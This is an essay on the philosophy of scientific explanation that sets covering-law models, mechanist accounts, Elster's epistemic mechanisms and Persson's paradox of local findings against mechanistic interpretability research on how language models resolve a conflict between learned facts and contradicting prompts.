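# Generality and Explanatory Power in Mechanistic Explanations of Neural Network Behaviour

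## Laws, mechanisms and the explanation of neural networks

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a phenomenon by describing a system's parts, what they do, and how their arrangement produces the phenomenon. Biologists explain the firing of a nerve cell this way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to explain neural networks the same way, by finding the internal parts that cause a network to give one output rather than another. Mechanistic explanations differ in scope, the range of cases they cover. One may cover nearly every living cell, while another covers only a single network and a single kind of input. Philosophers of science disagree about whether wide scope adds to an explanation's power, meaning how well it accounts for what it covers.

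A language model is a neural network that continues a text, and it learns many facts from its training text. A prompt can contradict these facts. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model may continue with "Apple", which it learned in training, or copy "Google" from the prompt. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, studied the same conflict with sentences like "The capital of Poland is London", and noted that it is unclear how a model will resolve it. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) reports that the language of the prompt also affects how often models accept a false statement.

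When a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, Ortu and colleagues describe a competition between two mechanisms, one for recalling facts and one for copying from the prompt. This description applies to every such prompt but doesn't predict which mechanism will prevail. Researchers can explain the outcome for one type of prompt by tracing which parts of the network determine it. But that explanation may not apply when the same conflict is phrased as a question, written in another language, or given to another model.

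If research establishes what happens in one setting but the finding does not apply to others, has it improved the explanation or only replaced a broad explanation with a narrow one? Is breadth part of what makes an explanation good?

### Explanation by covering law

The modern debate about scientific explanation begins with a model centred on generality. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) called the sentence describing the phenomenon the *explanandum* and the sentences accounting for it the *explanans*. It helps to state the explanandum precisely. "Why did this model print 'Google' just now?" and "Why do language models copy false statements from their prompts?" sound similar, but an answer to one can leave the other unanswered.

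On Hempel and Oppenheim's account, the explanans contains general laws and, where the explanandum is a particular event, statements of the conditions that held at the time. The explanation works if the explanandum follows logically from these. A covering law is a generalisation without exceptions that, together with the starting conditions, entails the event. In one of their examples, somebody plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury dips for a moment and then climbs quickly. The deduction runs as follows.

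1. Condition: the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury.
2. Condition: somebody puts the tube into hot water.
3. Law: glass conducts heat slowly.
4. Law: glass and mercury both expand as they warm.
5. Law: for the same rise in temperature, mercury expands considerably more than glass.
6. From 1, 2 and 3: the glass warms before the mercury does.
7. From 4 and 6: at first only the tube expands, so the mercury has more room and its level drops.
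8. From 4 and 5: once the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands by more than the tube, and its level rises.

Hempel and Oppenheim put four conditions on an argument of this kind. The conclusion must follow from the premises, and the premises must be true, be testable at least in principle by observation or experiment, and include laws without which the conclusion would not follow. Not every true generalisation is a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* repeats Hempel's example of a school board whose members all happen to be bald. Membership of the board does not explain anyone's baldness, whereas the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure does explain why a particular sample of gas expanded. How to distinguish laws from such accidental generalisations is still an open problem.

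Anyone who had stated the thermometer argument beforehand would have predicted the dip and the rise. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, and that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. By this severe standard, a tyre bursting at high speed is an incomplete explanation of why a car overturned, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. "Two mechanisms compete" is also incomplete, since it would have fit "Apple" and "Google" equally well. Hempel later made room for explanations that use statistical laws, which show that an event was highly probable rather than certain.

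The best-known objection to the model is that a person can deduce something without explaining it. People can calculate the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, or predict a storm from a falling barometer, but the shadow and the barometer don't cause what is deduced from them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science concludes that explanation is tied more closely to causes than to the ability to predict. Another objection is that strict laws are scarce. Many generalisations in biology, psychology and economics help explain things even though they have exceptions or hold only over a limited range. Under Mendel's law of segregation, for example, each of an organism's two versions of a gene has an equal chance of entering a sperm or egg cell, but there are known exceptions. Philosophers can either loosen the notion of a law to include such generalisations,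 or deny that they are laws and drop the requirement that every explanation contain one.

### The mechanistic alternative

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) argue in *Thinking About Mechanisms* that explanations in neurobiology and molecular biology describe mechanisms, and that universal laws have few applications in these fields, if any. They define mechanisms as entities and activities "organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up condition to a finishing condition. Entities are the things involved, and activities are what they do. When one nerve cell signals to another, it releases neurotransmitter molecules, which drift across the gap between the cells and bind to receptors on the second cell, and the voltage across that cell's membrane changes. For Machamer and colleagues, describing this sequence explains the signal. If a mechanism is written as A → B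 → C, the arrows stand for activities, and an explanation is incomplete if a researcher cannot say which activity an arrow stands for.

Laws sometimes help in such a description, as Ohm's law does for parts of nerve signalling, but often there are none. They point out that no law describes the regularities in how proteins bind to regions of DNA. They do keep a modest kind of regularity from the older picture, in that a mechanism works in the same way, always or for the most part, under the same conditions.

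In 1996 Stuart Glennan had already defined a mechanism underlying a behaviour as a complex system that produces the behaviour through the interaction of its parts "according to direct causal laws", a definition he restates in *Mechanisms* (Glennan 2010). Machamer and colleagues objected that such laws are rare, and that describing interactions leaves out how activities produce change. Glennan treats the complaint about laws as largely a matter of terminology. He uses "law" for a large class of non-accidental generalisations that support claims about what would have happened if things had been different, and many of these have restricted scope. Mendel's law of independent assortment counts, though it fails for genes that lie close together on one chromosome. He later dropped the word and spoke of invariant, change-relating generalisations, which state how a change in one part brings about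 a change in another. On activities, he replies that interactions can be productive too. He seems to be right that the definitions differ little, since both explain a behaviour by the particular organisation of a system and neither requires exceptionless laws.

Glennan and others have since settled on a "minimal" definition, under which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports that this definition is widely adopted. It deliberately omits the word "regular", which was in the definition of 2000, to admit mechanisms that work only once or irregularly. This matters for local explanations, which are determinate causal accounts that researchers establish for one setting and do not assume to hold in others. A local explanation can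 plainly describe a mechanism under the minimal definition. It can also do so under the definition of 2000, provided that the process runs the same way whenever the same conditions return.

Mechanists also distinguish between explaining a phenomenon by its earlier causes (etiological explanation) and explaining it by the parts that underlie it (constitutive explanation). The etiological explanation for a model's tendency to print "Apple" is in its training text, and the constitutive explanation is in the components that produce the word in response to the prompt. Interpretability researchers mostly seek constitutive explanations.

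Making an explanation more abstract does not by itself widen its scope. Machamer and colleagues use "schema" for an abstract description of a type of mechanism that researchers can fill in with known parts and activities. Their example, DNA → RNA → protein, omits nearly all the chemistry and covers most protein synthesis in most species. For some viruses the schema is only RNA → protein, and for retroviruses it is RNA → DNA → RNA → protein. These two schemas are just as abstract but cover far fewer cases.

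### Ontic and epistemic mechanisms

The discussion so far treats mechanisms as ontic, meaning that they exist in the world whether or not anybody has found them. A description of an ontic mechanism may still be poor. Machamer and colleagues use "sketch" for a description with missing stages, or with black boxes that nobody yet knows how to fill. When biologists fill in a black box, they improve the sketch without changing the mechanism in the cell.

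An epistemic mechanism is defined partly by what investigators do not know. Jon Elster's mechanisms in social science are an example, since he defines them as frequent causal patterns whose triggers or net effects are unknown. Under such a definition, a pattern no longer qualifies as a mechanism in a particular setting once someone discovers its trigger there, even though nothing else has changed.

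Describing a mechanism in models and diagrams does not make it epistemic, since every science describes its objects this way. But the same phrase can have either an ontic or an epistemic meaning. "Competing mechanisms" in a language model may mean that two sets of components push the output in opposite directions, which is an ontic claim that an experiment could refute. The phrase may instead express the epistemic claim that either answer could appear and nobody can tell which.

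### Internal and external validity

The internal validity of a causal finding is the degree to which it is correct about cause and effect in the setting where it was obtained. Its external validity is the degree to which it holds elsewhere. Suppose a team disables one part of a language model and the answer to the iPhone prompt changes from "Google" to "Apple". The claim that this part caused the copying has internal validity if the answer changed because the part was disabled, and not because of a fault in the code or in the choice of prompts. The claim's external validity depends on whether the part does the same thing for other prompts.

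*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reruns the experiments of Ortu and colleagues, then tests whether the findings hold under different conditions. The team turned the second sentence of the prompt into a question, replaced the opening word "Redefine" with words such as "Verify", sorted the prompts by subject matter, and moved to a larger model. A finding that held up in the rerun but failed under every one of these changes would be sound as a local explanation but mistaken as a general one.

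### Inside a neural network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Its *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers adjusted during training, and they ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes along the way, which vary with the input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing an algorithm that operates on the activations, transforming the data step by step.

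A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of activations for each token. The list passes through a stack of layers. In a typical design each layer contains an attention block, whose separate units (attention heads) move information from one token's position to another's, and a block called an MLP, which processes each position on its own. Both blocks add their results to a running total known as the residual stream. If x(l) is the stream after layer l, and a(l) and m(l) are the contributions of that layer's attention block and MLP, then

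x(l) = x(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l).

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable continuation. The competition over the iPhone is therefore a comparison of the logits of "Google" and "Apple". Because the blocks all add to the same stream, researchers can estimate how much each one raises or lowers either logit.

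A *component* is any internal part of a network that researchers single out for study, such as a layer, an attention head or a single neuron. One neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for *features*, patterns of activation that each correspond to one property of the input, such as being in French or naming a company. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a particular task. The *faithfulness* of such a proposal is how closely it matches what the network computes.

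Researchers test whether a component matters by intervening on it, in one of two basic ways. The simpler is ablation, or knockout, in which they remove the component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to an average value, then run the model again on the same prompt. If the answer changes, it depended on that component, at least for that prompt. Ortu and colleagues use a graded version of this method. They multiply a single attention value by a chosen factor, where zero removes the value and anything above one strengthens it.

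The other intervention, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of the model into another. A researcher might run the model on "iPhone was developed by", without the false sentence, and store its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the full prompt, replaces one component's activation with the stored value, and lets the computation continue. If the model now predicts "Apple" instead of "Google", the activation at that component carried information that made the difference between the two runs. The outcome depends on the choice of prompts as well as on the network.

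A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off a network's activations, such as whether the sentence in the prompt is true, without intervening on the network. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, just as a barometer reading predicts a storm but does not explain it. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations, not causal variables.

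Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate what it will do with any prompt by running it. This gives interpretability researchers an advantage over biologists, who rarely have a complete list of parts. The calculation also resembles a Hempelian deduction, with the prompt as the starting condition. Yet few people would accept a list of billions of multiplications as an explanation of why a model produced the word "Google", because the list does not separate the parts that matter from those that do not. Researchers usually want a much shorter account that covers many inputs. Sharkey and colleagues include this aim in their definition of the field, writing that earlier work on large networks focused on why a model made one particular decision, while mechanistic interpretability focuses on how a model solves a general class of problems. They also count someone as understanding a network's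 decision-making if that person can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

Requiring an explanation to hold for arbitrary inputs is demanding, because people use these systems under such varied conditions. A *deployment context* is the setting in which a trained model is used: the prompts it receives, the people who write them, the tools it can operate, the length of its input, and the stakes of the result. The same model may answer a pupil's one-line question about the iPhone and, an hour later, edit a company's accounts with a hundred pages of correspondence in the prompt. Researchers usually study a circuit on short prompts of a single design, and would need to establish its external validity separately for the pupil's question and for the accounts.

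## Elster's view: mechanisms explain while their conditions are unknown

In *A Plea for Mechanisms* (1998), the social theorist Jon Elster said that the social sciences have no lawlike generalisations, but that social scientists need not settle for description and narrative. He thought that mechanisms lie between laws and descriptions and can explain what people do. He reused the essay's title for the first chapter of *Alchemies of the Mind* (1999) and returned to the subject in *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007).

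Elster's doubts about laws grew over the years. In *Alchemies of the Mind* he calls the ideal of covering-law explanation in history and the social sciences "implausible and fragile". He recalls the historian Paul Veyne's discussion of a law that might explain Louis XIV's unpopularity, that any king who imposes excessive taxes becomes unpopular. A single popular king who imposed excessive taxes would refute it. A historian could add exceptions, say for kings who win their wars, but each exception leaves the law covering fewer reigns, and a law that fits only Louis XIV explains little more than a description of his reign would.

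### The definition

Elster defines mechanisms, roughly, as "frequently occurring and easily recognizable causal patterns" that are "triggered under generally unknown conditions ...". He says they allow us to explain but not to predict.

Because Elster defines mechanisms as "frequently occurring", a sequence of events that happened only once is not an Elsterian mechanism, however well documented it is, although it could be a mechanism under the minimal definition that Glennan and others now use. Elster is therefore committed to the view that a mechanism explains a case partly by grouping it with others.

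Elster takes many of the patterns from proverbs to show that they are easy to recognise. He prefers to define a proverb as a short phrase that everyone understands and that sums up a general principle or common situation. He doesn't treat familiarity as proof, and he warns that proverbs are not always wise.

The patterns must also be causal, but Elster distinguishes a mechanism from a causal chain, the series of steps leading from a cause to its effect. In earlier work he used "mechanism" for the chain itself, and he concedes that he should probably have chosen other terms. The nerve signal that Machamer and colleagues describe is closer to what he now calls a causal chain.

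The rest of the definition concerns what investigators do not know. Persson (2012), in *Mechanistic Explanation in Social Contexts*, distinguishes two types of mechanism. In type A, nobody knows which of several causal chains the circumstances will trigger. In type B, the circumstances trigger two opposed chains at once, and nobody knows their net effect.

### Unknown triggers

Elster's main example of type A comes from George Vaillant, who suggested that for every child who becomes an alcoholic in response to an alcoholic environment, another may respond by avoiding alcohol. Elster calls doing what your parents do conformism, and doing the opposite anticonformism. Nobody can predict which will shape a particular child. Persson gives the example of an animal that sometimes flees when it detects a predator and sometimes ignores it.

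Some children show neither reaction. Elster says an autonomous person is neither a conformist nor an anticonformist, and this makes averages hard to interpret. Suppose that the adult children of people who are not alcoholics have five drinks a week on average. If half the adult children of alcoholics have ten drinks a week and the other half have none, their average is also five. Comparing the averages would show no difference, whether all of the alcoholics' children had reacted to a parent's drinking or none had. Elster sees a similar ambiguity in elections, where some voters may switch to the front-runner in the polls and others to the underdog. He concludes that social scientists have to look at individuals to find out which mechanisms are operating.

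### Unknown net effects

The swimming example starts from a proverb, "The best swimmers drown". Elster says that it would be absurd as a law, since the tendency to drown does not invariably increase with skill. But some swimmers' confidence may grow faster than their skill, and they then take unwarranted risks. Elster says no more about swimmers than this. Persson, in *The Best Swimmers Drown*, an earlier paper, makes the type B structure explicit by adding training as the common cause. Training raises both skill and confidence. If the extra skill lowers a swimmer's risk by *s*, and the extra confidence raises it by *c*, then

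change in risk = *c* − *s*.

Whether training makes a swimmer safer depends on the sizes of both quantities, which may differ between swimmers. Knowing only that both are positive is therefore not enough to predict the effect.

Elster's clearest examples of type B are political. A tyrant's harsher punishments make his subjects more afraid to rebel, but also make them hate him more. In countries under German occupation during the Second World War, members of the resistance sometimes killed German soldiers to provoke reprisals, assuming that hatred would outweigh fear. But people sometimes turned their hatred on the resistance instead. In three Italian villages where German troops carried out savage reprisals in 1944, some villagers were still hostile to the partisans fifty years later.

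For type B mechanisms, knowing the net effect is not always enough to explain it, so Elster also wants to know how strong each chain is. He imagines that a superb meal in France last year has no overall effect on how much he enjoys eating now. The memory might give him pleasure while making ordinary French restaurants disappointing by comparison, so that two strong effects cancel out, or the meal might have neither effect. To separate these possibilities, he suggests looking at a case where only one effect should operate. If the French meal does not spoil his enjoyment of Greek food, his pleasure at a Greek restaurant will show the memory's effect alone.

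### Why mechanisms come in pairs

Many proverbs have an opposite. "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" goes with "Out of sight, out of mind", and "Haste makes waste" with "He who hesitates is lost". Elster finds similar pairs that no proverb expresses. A person who works very hard may keep up the same frantic pace on holiday, which he calls a spillover effect, or may relax completely, which he calls a compensation effect.

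Elster's definition helps explain this pairing. If a situation always produced the same reaction, researchers could state a law about it. Elster uses mechanisms for situations in which a familiar reaction often occurs but sometimes does not, often because people react in the opposite way. Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten (2018), in *Mechanisms, ceteris paribus laws and covering-law explanation*, count this pairing among the reasons why prediction is difficult. Not every mechanism has a partner, though; the proverb about swimmers, for example, has no familiar opposite.

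Elster also combines simple mechanisms into more complex ones, which he calls molecular. His example is an argument by Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote about American democracy in the nineteenth century. Critics feared that democracy would lead to licentious behaviour by giving people more opportunities for it. Tocqueville replied that democratic citizens, lacking a superior authority in politics, would look for one in religion, and that religion would restrain their desires. Elster thinks this argument is more plausible as a set of mechanisms than as a law. The first step is type A, because citizens might compensate for the lack of political authority by becoming religious, or might extend their habit of deciding for themselves to religion and believe less. The second step is type B, because if citizens do become religious, democracy expands their opportunities but also restrains their desires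 through religion, and the net effect on their behaviour could go either way.

Presumably something about the child or the home determines whether an alcoholic's child will drink, but nobody has found out what it is. Elster says he is not claiming any objective indeterminacy, a concept he thinks has little meaning outside quantum mechanics. He is therefore committed to an epistemic conception of mechanisms.

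### Explanation without prediction

Hempel and Oppenheim held that an adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. Elster disagrees, because people can often identify the cause of an event afterwards even if they could not have predicted which of several causes would operate. He points to biology, where nobody could have predicted a particular mutation, but biologists can explain a trait by citing the mutation that produced it and the reproductive advantage that preserved it.

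Elster applies the same reasoning to the alcoholic's child. Suppose she became an alcoholic, and investigators can show that she did so out of conformism. Conformism also appears in people's politics, religion and taste in clothes, so her drinking is less puzzling as an instance of this familiar pattern. Elster maintains that placing her case under the general pattern already explains it. He anticipates the objection that this explains nothing until someone shows why she became an alcoholic rather than a teetotaller. He grants that an account which showed this would be better, and that some of the opaqueness remains without it.

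His reply is reasonable if "Why does she drink?" and "Why does she drink rather than abstain?" are different questions. Conformism can answer the first without answering the second.

A more serious worry is that a pair of opposite mechanisms fits any outcome. If the child drinks, she is a conformist, and if she abstains, she is an anticonformist. Elster has some protection against this because he distinguishes explanation, which has to describe how something did happen, from storytelling, which describes how it might have happened. But he says in one sentence that, once we know how the child turned out, we "may suspect we know why", and in another that we have an explanation if we can show that the behaviour is an instance of one of the two mechanisms. The second version is the one to defend, and it requires evidence beyond the drinking itself, such as evidence that she copies her parents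 in many other habits or that she began to drink in order to be like them.

Elster also thinks that people can predict without explaining. According to the law of demand, consumers buy less of a good when its price rises. Economists can correctly predict this without knowing why consumers buy what they do, because consumers can afford less of the good whether they choose rationally, by tradition or at random.

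### Laws that do not explain

Elster also accepts the objection that a deduction from a law may not explain anything. In his first example, which works like the falling barometer, certain symptoms of a disease may always be followed by death but do not cause it. A law about the disease itself can also fail to explain a death. Elster describes a patient whose cancer is certain to kill her within a year, and who kills herself when the pain becomes unbearable. The law correctly implies that she will be dead by the end of the year, but the cancer did not kill her. In the revised edition of 2015, Elster writes a little more cautiously that the law about symptoms "may not explain" the death, where he had earlier written that it "does not".

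Elster's remedy is to trace the causal chain. Heavy smokers get lung cancer much more often than other people. Smoking might cause the cancer, or the same genes might predispose people both to nicotine addiction and to the disease. To show that smoking is the cause, researchers have to trace the physiological steps from smoking to cancer. Elster makes the same point with an invented law that high unemployment causes wars of aggression. Even if somebody proved that the link was universal and ruled out every plausible third factor, Elster would still want to know how unemployment causes wars. Perhaps the unemployed vote for populist leaders, who tend to start wars.

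These two statements are themselves generalisations, and Elster says that tracing a chain still relies on laws, though less abstract ones than before. He also says that an explanation becomes more credible as researchers spell out more of the chain. This commits him to the view that causal detail improves an explanation, at least when it shows how the cause produced the effect.

### What happens when the trigger is found

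Elster ranks explanation by law above explanation by mechanism, and mechanism above mere description. Only the right kind of law ranks first, since he thinks many generalisations that allow prediction explain badly. The swimming example shows the advantage of a mechanism over a description. As Persson points out, "Some of the best swimmers drown" is true but explains almost nothing. Adding that confidence can exceed skill makes it more informative.

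A law is more informative than a mechanism because it also specifies when to expect the outcome. Elster recommends explaining by mechanisms because it is often "the best we can do". But researchers can sometimes identify the conditions that trigger a mechanism and replace it with a law, "albeit usually a weak one".

A weak law gives the direction of a change but not its size. The law of demand is weak in this sense, and it even has exceptions, since some people want certain goods more because they are expensive. The law of gravitation is much stronger, because it specifies that the attraction between two objects is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Elster thinks the social sciences have no law like it. He therefore doesn't expect researchers to find exceptionless covering laws, which makes his replacement claim more modest.

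He supports the claim with an experiment on two opposed reactions to something people cannot have. They may want it less, as in the fable of the sour grapes, or want it more, like forbidden fruit. The experimenters asked people to rank four records by attractiveness. They told one group that each person would receive a randomly chosen record the next day, and another group that each person could choose one. The next day everyone learned that the record they had ranked third was unavailable, and ranked the four again. The people who had expected a random record now ranked the missing one lower, while those who had expected a choice ranked it higher. A control group, who heard nothing about a missing record, did not change their rankings. The trigger seems to have been a threat to people's freedom to choose. This makes the outcome predictable in the experiment, but it does not show that the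 same condition decides how people react to losing a job or a lover.

Elster's other example is about gifts. The common-sense view is that a gift makes people grateful, while moralists such as Montaigne and La Bruyère thought that it tends to make them resentful. The Roman writer Publilius Syrus proposed that the effect depends on the gift's size, with a small gift creating an obligation and a large one creating an enemy. (Elster admits that Syrus was writing about loans.) Specifying size as the trigger turns the pair of mechanisms into a "somewhat" lawlike statement.

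Elster makes this claim about triggers. He does not say that a law will also replace a type B mechanism once researchers know its net effect, although by his definition the pattern would no longer be a mechanism in that setting. Even for triggers, he must assume that researchers' findings will hold widely enough to count as laws. He recognises this difficulty in the case of gifts, saying that the exact size at which a gift causes resentment instead of gratitude is "highly context dependent". Someone who worked out that size for one office's staff would know what triggers resentment there, but Elster does not say whether this finding would be a law.

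## Persson's objection: more causal knowledge, less explanation

Persson argues that, on Elster's account, researchers can learn more about a causal pattern and become able to explain less. They start with a pattern that occurs in many settings, then study one setting closely to find out what triggers the pattern there or what its net effect is. For example, they might find out how large a gift the staff of one office will resent. This is useful to know, but they may have no reason to think it is true of any other office. Persson calls this local scientific growth, and he thinks that research in the social sciences often ends this way.

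One of Persson's examples is emergency planning. Planners have a good general idea of how people behave, but they exaggerate how well they can predict what people will do under a particular plan. The usual advice is to add social scientists to the planning team. Baruch Fischhoff, who briefed a committee of the US Congress on gaps in the country's plan for pandemic flu, said of such work, "This is research that we know how to do". If it succeeds, planners will be able to predict how Americans will respond to warnings about pandemic flu. They still won't be able to predict how people in general respond to warnings, as a covering law would allow them to do.

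### The argument step by step

Persson (2012), in *Social mechanisms and explaining how*, compares what investigators can explain at an earlier time, t1, and at a later time, t2. In the argument that follows, P is a cause, Q is its effect and E is the environment the investigators study.

1. At t1, investigators explain an event in E by an Elsterian mechanism: "If P, then sometimes Q."
2. By t2, they have resolved the mechanism's conditions in E, and can say: "In E, if P, then Q."
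3. An Elsterian mechanism must have an unknown trigger or an unknown net effect.
4. From 2 and 3: the new claim does not describe an Elsterian mechanism, since neither is unknown in E any longer.
5. The new claim is true of fewer situations than the old one.
6. A claim that is less general than a mechanism is not a law.
7. From 5 and 6: the new claim is not a law.
8. Only laws and mechanisms explain.
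9. From 4, 7 and 8: the new claim does not explain the event.
10. The old mechanism does not explain it either, because its conditions in E are no longer unknown.
11. From 9 and 10: at t2 the investigators cannot explain an event that they could explain at t1.

If the research has identified a trigger, such as the size of a gift, the trigger becomes part of P or of the description of E.

Persson applies the argument to drowning. At t1, investigators explain a man's drowning by the mechanism behind "The best swimmers drown". By t2 they have discovered in detail how middle-aged white men come to misjudge the danger and take unwarranted risks, without having to give up anything they believed at t1. On Elster's account, though, they can no longer explain the man's death.

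Persson does not accept this conclusion himself. He thinks it is absurd, and infers that something is wrong with Elster's definition of a mechanism.

### Three options for Elster

Persson considers three things Elster could say about "In E, if P, then Q": that it explains as a law, that it explains as a mechanism, or that it explains nothing.

Elster turns to mechanisms because the social sciences have so few laws. Calling an internally valid finding about one setting a law would undermine that reason, because the social sciences would then have plenty of laws.

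Calling the new explanation a mechanism contradicts Elster's definition, because nothing relevant is still unknown in E. Elster could instead use the old, general mechanism, which still has unknown conditions outside E. Persson finds this "utterly strange", because somebody who has discovered that P causes Q in E can already explain Q there, and adding that P sometimes causes Q does not help her. The old mechanism is now useful only for situations the new explanation does not cover.

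Persson takes seriously the option of saying that the claim explains nothing. He grants that more detail does not always make a better explanation, and that irrelevant detail can ruin one. But the details here are causes of the event. In Elster's invented example of unemployment causing wars, it would be very odd if finding out how unemployment leads to war destroyed the explanation by leaving too little unknown.

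Persson (2012), in *Social laws should be conceived as a special case of mechanisms*, attributes the problem to a gap in Elster's scheme. Researchers can add enough causal knowledge to a mechanism that it no longer counts as one, but not enough to make it a law.

### Two senses of "local"

Persson says a causal finding can be local in two ways. It is local in its *intended application* if researchers do not assume that it holds wherever the mechanism occurs. For example, economists may find a robust relation between inflation and real income growth in some economies but hesitate to claim that it holds in the rest. A finding is local in its *validity* if researchers do generalise it but are wrong. Elster claims that once researchers find what triggers a mechanism, a law replaces the mechanism. His claim fits only the cases in which researchers generalise the finding and are right.

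Findings that are valid only locally are harder for Elster. If the economists are just being cautious, their relation may hold everywhere, and Elster could say that they have found a law without realising it. But this reply fits badly with the rest of his account, because he defines mechanisms by what investigators do not know. It would be strange for him to say that they explain something by a law they are not prepared to assert.

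A defender of Elster could also say that explanations are easier to generalise to new settings than bare causal findings, because researchers who know how a cause produces its effect have a better idea of what must be present elsewhere for the effect to recur. Persson agrees that this helps, but he points out that every explanation leaves out many features of the setting, which researchers can only assume are irrelevant. He cites the psychologist Donald Campbell's principle that researchers should be most confident in generalising an effect to cases that closely resemble the original in treatment, setting, population, outcome and year. Their confidence should fall as cases become less similar, and they do not need to know exactly where the finding stops holding.

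Persson gives two cases from social science. One concerns terror management theory, a psychological theory which holds that people reminded of their own death try to secure a symbolic immortality. It also holds that self-esteem reduces anxiety, because people with self-esteem believe they are a vital part of their own worldview. Suppose researchers find that the anxiety of a group of college students depends on whether they believe they are meeting their teachers' high standards. If the theory is right, this relation should be stronger in some cultures than in others, since worldviews differ in how much they value pleasing a teacher. Persson notes that researchers had tested the theory largely in the United States, and otherwise mainly in other Western countries. He repeats a question from Heine, Harihara and Niiya, who had studied the theory in Japan, about whether it describes people in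 general or only "a motivational system of individualists". He leaves the question open, so the case concerns how far researchers were entitled to generalise and does not establish that the theory fails outside the West.

The other case does include a failure. Monetarists hold that inflation is purely a matter of money, and that the growth of consumer prices depends on three quantities:

growth of prices = *f*(growth of the money supply, growth of real income, expected cost of holding money).

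The economist K. G. Saini tested this explanation on six Asian countries in a 1982 study. Persson reports that prices in Sri Lanka developed as the model implied, but that Saini found the model "totally inadequate" for South Korea. Saini conjectured that in developing countries, part of the growth in the money supply may be caused by changes in institutions and economic structure, which the model leaves out.

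The two cases suggest different reasons why an explanation may not apply elsewhere. It may depend on a background feature, such as an individualist culture, that people elsewhere lack. Or it may omit a variable that makes no difference while conditions are stable, and fail when that variable changes. Researchers can add the omitted variable to the model, which may then cover South Korea as well as Sri Lanka. A missing background feature is a more lasting limit, because even a complete explanation would not apply where the feature is absent.

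Neither case follows one mechanism from t1 to t2. Persson does not describe a time when economists explained Sri Lankan inflation by an Elsterian mechanism, and he says only that "we may assume" the model captures what happens in stable conditions. A good statistical fit would not establish this, since a model can fit a country's prices without capturing what causes them. The cases therefore support the claim that determinate findings in social science often have narrow scope, but they are not recorded instances of the paradox. Persson's argument does not need a recorded instance, since he says that the mere possibility of the situation would be a conceptual problem for Elster, even if the situation rarely arose.

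### The swimmers again

Persson had already raised two objections of this kind in his earlier paper on the proverb about swimmers, before he distinguished local from general findings. He wrote that paper after a warm Swedish summer in which 46 people drowned in July alone. The Swedish Life Saving Society blamed both poor swimming ability and overconfidence. One of its staff said that many people, especially men, believe they can swim 2,000 metres in a cold lake because they once did it in a heated pool.

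Psychologists measure overconfidence by comparing how sure people are with how often they are right. For swimmers, this becomes

overconfidence = average confidence of getting back to shore − proportion of swims that end safely.

If swimmers are on average 95% sure of getting back and 80% of the swims end safely, their overconfidence is 0.15. But nearly all swims end safely. If 999 in 1,000 do, overconfidence cannot exceed 0.001, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. Persson concludes that the measure is useful only if researchers restrict it to difficult swims that resemble the fatal ones. Researchers then learn about those swims, but little about swimming in general.

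Persson also distinguishes *outcome risk*, which concerns what may happen, from *epistemic risk*, which concerns how little the decision-maker knows about it. A roulette player who assumes the wheel is fair takes only an outcome risk, but one who suspects tampering has to consider an epistemic risk as well. Persson suggests that skill directly lowers a swimmer's outcome risk, whereas confidence affects the decision to swim by changing how dangerous the water seems and how sure the swimmer is of that judgement.

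This more detailed account could undermine the type B mechanism, whose net effect *c* − *s* (confidence less skill) is unknown, in either of two ways. Under Persson's *structural change objection*, the mechanism disappears if skill and confidence turn out to affect different things, one a swimmer's physical exposure to danger and the other his decisions. Researchers then have two separate effects to explain and no net effect, although the mechanism's two parts are better explained than before. Under his *known consequence objection*, the mechanism disappears if the two chains do affect the same risk and the new details allow researchers to work out *c* − *s* for a given swimmer, because the net effect is then no longer unknown.

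The structural change objection is less damaging to Elster than the known consequence objection. Persson concedes that the thing to be explained has changed, and losing the answer to a question that researchers have stopped asking is not obviously a loss. In the known consequence objection, researchers are still asking how training affects a swimmer's risk, and they now have a better answer. The 2012 argument extends the known consequence objection from net effects to triggers.

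Persson accepts that some of this new knowledge may be a covering-law explanation, if researchers happen to add a missing law or starting condition. The rest would belong to a new level between mechanism and description, which he calls "causation without laws". On Elster's account, knowledge at this level would not explain anything.

### Is a universal claim about one setting a law?

"In E, if P, then Q" allows no exceptions within E, so it might seem to be a law. In the 2012 article, Persson's main reason for denying this is that it is less general than the mechanism it replaces. That is correct if generality means scope. But the mechanism gains its wider scope by ruling out very little in each case, since "If P, then sometimes Q" is compatible with both Q and its absence. Persson must therefore also assume that a law needs wide scope, however much it rules out where it applies. He states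 this assumption in his swimming paper, where he writes that laws apply to many different kinds of systems, have few or no exceptions and are not easily disturbed, whereas mechanisms can be specific, unevenly distributed and fragile.

Elster would probably accept the assumption, since he dismisses a law about unpopular kings that fits only Louis XIV. Other philosophers use the word "law" more broadly. Glennan, for example, once applied it to generalisations with restricted scope. Elster could do the same, but then the social sciences would have many laws and he would have less need of mechanisms.

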